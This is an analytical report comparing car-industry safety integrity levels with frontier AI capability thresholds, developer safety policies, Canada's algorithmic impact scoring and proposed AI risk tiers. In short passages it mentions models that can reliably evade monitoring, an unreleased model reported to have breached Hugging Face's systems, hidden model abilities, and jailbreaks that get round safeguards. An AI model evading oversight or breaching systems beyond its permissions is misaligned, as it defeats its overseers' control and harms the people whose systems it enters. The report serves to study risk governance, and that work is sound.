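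OpenAI's two levels differ mainly in when safeguards must be in place, which is before release for a model at High and during development for one at Critical. OpenAI had not worked out what the Critical safeguards should be, so it promised to halt further development until it had. Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a relevant level, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe.

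OpenAI's promise to halt development may already apply. In August 2026 the company said that an upcoming system, Astra, may have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching these thresholds. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But the ban on further development ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company can meet that condition by rewriting the framework. The value of the promise therefore depends on how demanding the new safeguards are.

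### The tiers required in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to set thresholds of this kind. They must consider four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they normally define tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached.

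OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, responds to the Code by setting out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For cyberattacks and weapons, tier 1 covers models that add little to what is publicly available, and tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. Tier 2, for example, describes a model that works roughly as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. OpenAI has not set out tiers for manipulation, arguing that monitoring after release deals with that risk better than testing beforehand.

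The framework also includes a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. ISO 26262 has a similar rule for analysts who are unsure which of two classes applies.

### Abilities, events and risks

A capability threshold describes what a model could enable, while an ASIL rates a particular event in a particular situation. OpenAI's High threshold for biology specifies a user (a novice), an outcome (a known biological or chemical threat) and a baseline (the tools of 2021). It does not include how many novices would try, or how likely suppliers, police or health services would be to stop them, which would be the nearest counterparts of ASIL's exposure and controllability factors. Severity, the third ASIL factor, varies little between thresholds because developers write them only for very large harms.

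A model can move up a tier because it has become more capable, even if nobody uses it differently, whereas a steering motor does not get a higher ASIL just for being stronger. OpenAI also asks how much a model adds to the danger that already exists, but car engineers do not lower a rating because other cars on the road are dangerous too.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish three kinds of threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Compute thresholds are based on the resources used to develop a model, and capability thresholds on what the model can do. Risk thresholds limit the risk itself, for instance by capping how many percentage points a model may add to the yearly chance of a given amount of damage. The three researchers consider risk thresholds the most principled, because risk is what people ultimately care about, but also the hardest to evaluate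 reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator will accept an added risk of a successful attack of at most one in 1,000 per year, and that 100 people attempt an attack each year. The model can then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most about one in 100,000. Testers would look for the ability that produces an increase of that size and put the threshold just below it. The number of attempts and the effect of the ability would be rough estimates, but other people could see and dispute them.

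Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework includes a calculation that derives its capability thresholds from an amount of harm. Two OpenAI documents suggest that the company did not set its thresholds this way. The *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. If OpenAI had calculated its thresholds from the amount of harm, the lower figure would probably have produced stricter ones, but the two documents describe dangerous abilities in nearly identical terms.

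Google DeepMind's wording comes closer to a risk threshold, since it refers to additional expected harm. But it does not define how much harm is severe, so a reader can't check where a model should fall. The ASIL table at least shows the trade-off it makes between severity and likelihood.

### The rise and revision of AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came closer than any other developer's to the car industry's ladder of named levels. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) have an abbreviation similar to the industry's ASILs, but Anthropic modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set how strictly a laboratory must contain the organisms it handles. ASL-1 covered models with no meaningful catastrophic risk, and ASL-2 covered those with early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic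 misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later. As GovAI recounts, it promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level for which it lacked adequate protections.

Within a year, Anthropic had trouble complying with the details of its policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from that period. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The company judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

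Anthropic then gradually moved away from a single scale of levels. In October 2024 it stopped using "ASL" for models and kept the term only for sets of safeguards. It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to a biology threshold and far from one for AI research, so a single level could not describe it. ISO 26262 avoids this problem by rating hazardous events instead of whole cars.

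Anthropic switched on ASL-3 protections for the first time in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model crossed the biology threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. A week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's restrictions) than through theft by an employee. That reasoning is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before it first applied.

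As models improved, it became harder to show that they had not crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but called such assessments "more subjective than we would like". A few months later METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

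### Version 3 and the turn to arguments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the company's central public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, changed that commitment in two ways.

First, Anthropic stopped defining levels for future models. In Appendix B of its current policy, it explains that specific lists of controls for abilities that do not yet exist had proved too rigid. It prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue, and which attackers or insiders the argument must cover. It still uses the name ASL-3 for protections already in place. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of the new approach, which is that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are good enough.

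Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. Its section on AI acting against its developer rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the analysis has covered the right threats. A reader can challenge each claim separately, but no list fixed in advance specifies how strong the evidence for each must be.

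Second, Anthropic separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the lower biology threshold, the two are close, since Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own recommendation. They are far apart for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer show that not even its chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe, but does not promise to meet that recommendation by itself. Its own plans include ambitious security research, logging and analysis of all critical AI development, and regular checks of its models' behaviour.

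Anthropic defends the change by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while less careful rivals continued, the rivals would set the pace and the company would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Mowshowitz, a critic of the change, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy is designed around flexibility. Both points can be right. The argument about rivals explains why it might be unwise to promise to pause even if others don't, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

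Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. It redefined the threshold for automated research in April and again in July, noting that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed July's version 3.4 as current. By contrast, the 2018 revision of ISO 26262 left the car industry's rating table unchanged.

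### Commitments that depend on competitors

Some of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on what other companies do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
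| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

If one rival is close behind and careless, neither of the first two rows applies, and Anthropic has made no promise to delay. It gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

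OpenAI's competitor clause lets it weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the revised framework, although several praised OpenAI for publishing it.

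The ASIL system has no similar clause. A manufacturer can't lower its rating for unintended steering from D to C just because a rival sells worse steering. Car makers have less need for one, since they share a standard, whereas each AI developer writes its own policy.

### A threshold reached: automated research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under the policy, one way to meet it is for AI progress to run at twice both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81.

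The evidence was close to the threshold for months. In its August report, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of less than two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

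METR's broader study, also from November, estimated that recent progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but the range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot easily check the estimate.

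Days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Considering expectations makes sense because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But forecasts are harder to check than test scores, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

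Meeting the threshold brought Anthropic's own plans into effect but did not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic had already completed one of those plans, which was to find jailbreaks more effectively than all the participants in its bug-bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates the completion to 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison involving its biological-weapons filters. The threshold therefore triggered planned work and closer scrutiny, a much weaker role than the first policy gave to reaching a new level.

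### Placing a model: the biology judgements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's two biology thresholds differ in whom the model helps. The lower one concerns people with basic technical training and weapons that already exist. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the company treated the model as having reached this lower threshold, so ASL-3 protections apply.

In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns a well-funded team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. Without advanced AI, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to design and spread a new weapon. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of the specialist, from design to release, for a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

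Nobody can test this directly, because a complete test would mean making the weapon. Evaluators have to test parts of the work and judge whether success on those parts would add up to success on the whole. Trials that measure how much AI helps novices are relevant to the lower threshold but provide little evidence about the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's verdict but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

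An engineer who rates a steering fault also relies on judgement, but has crash records and driving data, and can trigger the fault on a test track. For novel weapons, the main evidence is expert opinion about something that has not happened. Treating a threshold as crossed when in doubt is sensible for the lower threshold, where Anthropic already runs the protections. Doing so for the higher threshold is more burdensome, because it would require stronger protections across more kinds of scientific work, including legitimate research.

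### Proposals to limit the pace

Capability thresholds apply to what models can do, but developers have also begun to discuss limits on how fast those abilities grow. Anthropic argued in its October 2026 roadmap that rules on releasing dangerous models may also need to address the pace of research. It plans to publish a framework by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

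OpenAI's leaders suggested a single number. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

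perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

In this formula, p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if the probability is one in five, its perplexity is 5, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it could cause harm. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one had learned to plan a cyberattack. However, developers could calculate perplexity for every model with little compute, and a shared limit would leave less room for argument than a phrase like "meaningful help".

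Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at long projects without improving its ability to predict text, so a limit on perplexity could slow one route to dangerous abilities while encouraging another.

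## Can AI systems be rated on a structured scale as car hazards are?

AI systems with a fixed use can largely be rated on a structured scale. In Canada's federal government, departments already answer a scored questionnaire about each automated decision system. The score places the system at one of four levels, each with its own duties. General-purpose models are harder to rate because consequences can only be rated for a particular use.

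### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Canadian rules cover administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a permit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 federal institutions are subject to the rules. The rules apply to systems developed or bought after April 2020, including simple rule-based software and tools that only advise an officer.

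The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that a department fills in when design of a system begins and again before the system goes into use. The department publishes the final result. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what counts |
|---|---|---|---|
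| Project | 10 | 22 | Whether the service reaches disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | What it can do and who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether anyone can explain its outputs |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The line of business, such as benefits or policing |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern mitigation, such as audit trails, consultation and ways to appeal. A department takes 15% off its risk score if it earns at least 80% of these points, and nothing otherwise. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III and anything higher is Level IV.

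Suppose a benefits system scores 90 risk points, which is 53% of 169 and makes it Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, just over the 80% mark, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at Level III.

Unlike an ASIL, the Canadian level takes some built-in protection into account, but this protection can lower a system by at most one level. Carrying out the duties that come with a level does not lower it.

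The expert review duties in this table come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which sets out the current rules. The other rows follow the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, published before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | Several experts and at least two independent reports |
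| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

In its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the government proposed raising the requirements for Level I, the lowest level, to include basic staff training, approval from an assistant deputy minister and people able to override the systems' decisions.

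### What the Canadian score keeps from the automotive method

Severity can be rated for AI systems too, but it covers more than it does for cars. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a draft of the questions from that spring, officials grade a decision's possible effects from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", with separate grades for rights and freedoms, equality and privacy, health, economic interests and the environment. They also grade how long the effects could last and whether they could be reversed. A car engineer grading injuries does not consider most of these factors.

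Exposure has only a loose counterpart, the share of clients the system will apply to, which officials report in bands from 0–25% up to 100%. A programme that uses the system for all of its 200 applicants falls in the same band as one that uses it for all of its five million. The share also doesn't indicate how often an error would be dangerous, as the automotive exposure classes do.

For controllability, officials state whether the system makes the decision or supports an officer who does, and whether there is a non-automated alternative if the system fails. They do not have to estimate how many people would avert the harm in time, which is the automotive test. The system counts as partially automated even if the officer approves every recommendation without reading it.

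The arithmetic also differs, because adding ASIL classes approximates multiplying probabilities, while Canadian points weight many separate reasons for caution. A low score on one does not indicate how likely another is. A system with the maximum score for impact and no other points would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, and fall in Level II. So would a system with the maximum for data and no points for impact, at 33%. Such extremes are unlikely, because real systems with grave effects usually handle personal data and get points for it. But the level measures how much care a project needs for many reasons, so it is a weaker guide than an ASIL to how much harm an error would do.

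The rule for missing information is harder to defend. When officials don't know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs them to choose the option with the lowest score. Under ISO 26262, analysts choose the higher class when in doubt. From Level II upwards, expert reviewers must check the answers and confirm the level, which would catch some of these gaps. But a team that knows little about its system could be rated Level I and so avoid this review.

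### One model, four ratings

A Canadian department that uses an existing system for a different service, or hands it to another department, must treat it as new and assess it again, because whether the rules apply depends on how the system is used. A chatbot that directs the public to government websites is outside the rules, as the Government of Canada explains in its guide on scope, while one that recommends a course of action to an officer is inside them, even if both use the same software.

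The automotive table gives the same result. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to recommend drug doses. A wrong dose could kill, so severity is S3. The hospital routinely uses the model for drugs where a wrong dose is dangerous, so exposure is E4. The level then depends on who checks the recommended doses.

| Use of the model (illustration) | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
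| Recommends doses; a pharmacist catches about 99% of dangerous errors | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| Recommends doses; a pharmacist catches 90% or somewhat more | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Recommends doses; nobody checks | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Suggests recipes; a bad one causes a mild upset stomach, and almost every cook would notice the mistake | S1 | E4 | C1 | QM |

The pharmacist counts towards controllability because they are a person outside the software who can stop the harm. A dose limit built into the software would be one of the item's own mechanisms, so the engineer would leave it out of the rating. The hospital would also need evidence for its choice of class. Out of 1,000 dangerous recommendations, about ten would get past a pharmacist at C1 and up to 100 at C2. A hospital could find out which figure is closer by planting known errors in a trial.

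The recipe rating holds only for the event described. Suggesting a recipe containing nuts to someone with a severe allergy is a different hazardous event with a higher severity, and it needs its own rating. Every row can still be rated because each specifies the use and the people who could intervene. The hospital has that information, but the company that trained the model generally does not, so whoever puts a general-purpose model to a particular use is the natural party to assign the level.

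### Does AI need integrity levels of its own?

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, the safety engineers Braband and Schäbe (2020) considered whether AI fits the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 was adapted. Braband worked for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

They argue that the existing method of assigning a SIL needs no change. An engineer sets the level by looking at what would happen if the control system behaved wrongly, and treats the system as a black box, so it makes no difference whether it contains ordinary code or a neural network. In their examples, a nursing robot that hands out medicine would certainly need a SIL, and an assistance system that a human can always override normally would not. Whether face recognition needs one depends on what its result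 triggers.

The difficulty comes after a level is assigned, when engineers must show that the system meets it. Engineers treat ordinary software as deterministic, so its faults are design mistakes that careful work can remove. A trained model is a statistical estimate and will be wrong some of the time even if nobody made a mistake. Braband and Schäbe propose counting those errors toward the limit on random failures. At SIL 3, the whole system must average less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. If hardware failures accounted for half of that limit, the model's errors would have to fit within the other half.

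They work through a deliberately simple case, a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. Measurements of each kind follow a normal distribution, with means m_L and m_R and standard deviations σ_L and σ_R. The classifier answers "left" at or below a cut-off z and "right" above it. Its two error rates are:

left objects called right = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L)

right objects called left = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R)

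Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean. If the cut-off is three standard deviations from both means, each error rate is about 0.13%. For one error in ten million decisions, the cut-off must be about 5.2 standard deviations from each mean. In practice, the means and standard deviations are estimated from a sample, so the error rates are uncertain too.

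Engineers can do this calculation only because they have assumed the right distribution, which is why Braband and Schäbe call the example academic. The alternative is to run the system and count failures. By their figures, a claim of SIL 4 would then take 300 million hours without a failure, or 1,000 machines running day and night for 34 years. They conclude that assessors have to examine the model itself, which gets harder the more flexible the model is. This is a serious problem for language models, which are far more flexible than anything in the example.

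Andrew Lohn's *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* lines up the safety levels used in several industries by approximate failure rate, with ASIL D near one failure in 100 million hours and ASIL A near one in a million hours. Lohn concedes that reading the levels as failure rates does the standards a disservice, but he wanted to give AI designers a rough target. The best image classifiers of 2020 were wrong more than once in 100 attempts. A system that classifies ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so it would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail at most once in 1,000 hours, the least demanding aviation target.

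Even that figure would apply only to images like those in the test. Developers usually measure accuracy on examples set aside from the same collection as the training data, but a system in use will meet situations unlike any of them. Lohn therefore wants testers to measure performance on unfamiliar inputs as well. Models have become more accurate in the six years since his figures, but a high score on familiar data still does not establish how often a system will fail in use.

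Both works use industry's existing levels rather than setting out a new scale for AI, and both find that the hard part is proving a system meets a given level.

### Tiers for general-purpose models

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gathered experts to discuss what standard risk tiers for advanced AI might look like. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), bases the tiers on expected harm and recommends three ways of estimating it, in order of preference.

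Developers should estimate the likelihood and severity of harm in numbers where the data allow. Cyberattacks are the most promising case, according to the memo. Security specialists have long experience of measuring such risks, victims already report incidents, and small harms will probably appear before large ones because AI will get through weak defences first. For harms that are hard to quantify, such as damage to fundamental rights, developers should write a set of representative scenarios. The top tier would apply if a scenario had fully occurred, and lower tiers would apply if there were only partial signs of it. Developers should sort models by capability only if scenarios are also unworkable.

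This is roughly the reverse of what developers do now, since their published thresholds mostly describe abilities. Caputo and colleagues accept that ability tests will remain the starting point, but want developers to add what the tests leave out, including who might misuse a model, how skilled those people are and how likely they are to get past the safeguards. Governments are better placed than companies to find out some of this. A model could then move up a tier without changing, for instance because someone discovered a new jailbreak. An ASIL also changes with the driving situation, even if the steering motor stays the same.

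To show how a tier might combine likelihood and severity, the memo supposes that an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one are both acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one are not. The numbers are only illustrative, but hardly anyone could estimate the effects of a language model well enough to tell 85% from 95%. The automotive classes are about ten times apart, so a fairly rough estimate usually falls in the right one.

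Caputo and colleagues would partly address measurement error by adding a safety buffer as wide as the likely error, and wider in the higher tiers. Suppose a tier begins at a 1% chance of serious harm and the estimates could be too low by a factor of three. A developer would then place any model with an estimated chance above about 0.33% in that tier. Better measurement would shrink the buffer, which gives developers a reason to improve their measurements.

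The memo treats safeguards differently from the automotive method. Developers could apply safeguards to bring a model down a tier, choosing the cheapest sufficient combination, or a regulator could prescribe them. The first option works only if attackers cannot get round the safeguards. If they can, the experts think an extremely capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever its developer has added. They do not say where the boundaries between tiers should lie, and they hold that governments and the public should decide how much risk to accept.

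The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, proposed a simpler scheme in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The scheme counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree. Autonomy means carrying out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight. Generality means handling a wide range of tasks, including ones the system was not trained for. Intelligence means performing as well as human experts.

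| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One property | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two properties | Registration | An approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set limit |
| 3 | All three properties | Approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specification, including that people can switch it off |
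| 4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

The scheme is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to foresee how customers will use a model, but it ignores consequences. An expert-level program that only recommends drug doses and one that only suggests recipes would both be in tier 1, as each has intelligence without generality or autonomy. The Future of Life Institute lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. That puts it in tier 2, above the program that recommends doses.

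Severity and exposure, two of the three automotive factors, have no counterpart here. The third, controllability, has one in autonomy and in the institute's argument that systems with all three properties are the hardest to control. Counting the properties also treats them as interchangeable, although a system that acts alone and one that knows a great deal could go wrong in very different ways.

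The leading models can also all end up at the top of a scale like this. In February 2025 the institute placed OpenAI's o3 in tier 2, because it was general and expert-level but not strongly autonomous. Since then developers have released agents that complete long software projects with little supervision, and the leading models would probably count as strong in all three properties and need the mathematical proof required in tier 3. The institute describes neural networks as unverifiable black boxes and expects developers to meet the requirement by having AI write a different kind of software that people could check. Until then, tier 3 is in effect a ban on deployment, and it groups slightly dangerous models with very dangerous ones.

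### What a rating adds when its inputs are judgements

Most of the numbers and classes in these schemes are somebody's opinion. Structuring them is still useful, partly because people have to write down each judgement separately, so a critic can see which one to dispute and what evidence would bear on it.

In the dose example, if the hospital claims level B and an inspector thinks it should be C, they agree about the severity and exposure but disagree about how many errors the pharmacist catches, which they can count. If the hospital had only called its system "moderate risk", they might have argued for a long time before realizing that they disagreed about the pharmacist's catch rate.

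A structured scale also lets people compare assessments. Canadian departments publish theirs, so anyone can see whether two departments answered the same question differently about similar systems. This only works if departments complete the assessments. When the tool was new, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that the only assessment submitted was the Treasury Board's own.

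The usual objection is that a score makes guesses look like measurements. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that scores from tools such as Canada's can create risks of their own if people make errors or misread them, especially where guidance is poor. The Canadian scale is open to this criticism because two points out of 169 can change a system's level, and nobody can judge the effects of a benefits system that precisely. Going from 42 points (24.9%) to 44 (26.0%) moves a system from Level I to Level II, where the department must find an outside expert to review it and must publish the review.

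Much of the trouble, though, comes from the answers rather than from adding them up. "Moderate" and "high" impact are hard to tell apart without a defined standard. In remarks recorded on openparliament.ca, someone who worked on the Canadian directive recalled that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one. The automotive classes are also rough, but each severity class has an injury threshold, so other engineers can show that an analyst chose the wrong class. A regulator who wants to avoid false precision would do better to define a few broad classes by observable criteria than to give up scoring, because an official who decides without a score is just as uncertain, and others have a harder time seeing where the uncertainty lies.

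## Can the rigor of safety work be graded for AI as it is for cars?

A rating is useful only if it changes the work that follows. For cars, a higher ASIL requires stricter methods for writing and testing software, tighter limits on hardware failures, and more independent reviewers. AI regulators could copy the rule about reviewers now. The methods are harder to copy because engineers have not agreed on which ones make a trained model safe enough for a given level.

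### Methods for software

ISO 26262 lists software methods in tables with a column for each ASIL. At each level, the standard highly recommends a method ("++"), recommends it ("+"), or is neutral ("o"). *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods, from coding rules to tests of the whole system. Some prevent faults, some help engineers find and repair them, and some keep a remaining fault from causing a failure. A team may use a different method if it can justify the choice.

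Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce the table for handling errors while the software is running:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery, such as repeating an operation | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation: giving priority to the functions that matter most for safety | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy, such as running two different programs side by side | o | o | + | ++ |
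| Codes that correct corrupted data | + | + | + | + |

The expensive step here is from C to D, where a team normally has to write a second, different program for the same job.

Another table covers how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. Statement coverage means the tests run every line. According to *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015), the standard highly recommends it at levels A and B but only recommends it at C and D, because stricter measures apply there. Branch coverage means every decision has gone each way at least once. *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019) describes it as suitable for levels A to C. At D, the standard highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

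Suppose a steering program should cut power to the motor if the current is too high or a sensor reading is implausible. One test with too much current runs every line. Branch coverage adds a test in which nothing is wrong and the power stays on. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had set the sensor limit so high that the check never triggered. MC/DC requires a third test, in which only the sensor reading is implausible, and that test would expose the mistake. But if the programmer had forgotten the sensor check altogether, the code would contain only one condition, and two tests could achieve full MC/DC without revealing the omission.

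### Targets for hardware

Electronic parts fail at random, so ISO 26262 gives hardware numerical targets. The first is the rate of random failures that would violate a safety goal. The second is the share of faults that cannot cause such a violation directly, for instance because a safety mechanism catches them. The third concerns hidden faults, which do no harm until something else fails too. Texas Instruments (2020), a chip maker, lists the values:

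| ASIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Single faults covered | Hidden faults covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | At most 10^-7 | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| C | At most 10^-7 | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| D | At most 10^-8 | At least 99% | At least 90% |

According to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO* (2016), meeting the failure-rate target is required at levels C and D but only recommended at B, and level A has no target. The article assumes that a car runs for about 9,500 hours in its lifetime. At the ASIL D limit, a million cars would then have about 95 dangerous failures over their lifetimes for a given safety goal. At the limit for B and C, they would have about 950.

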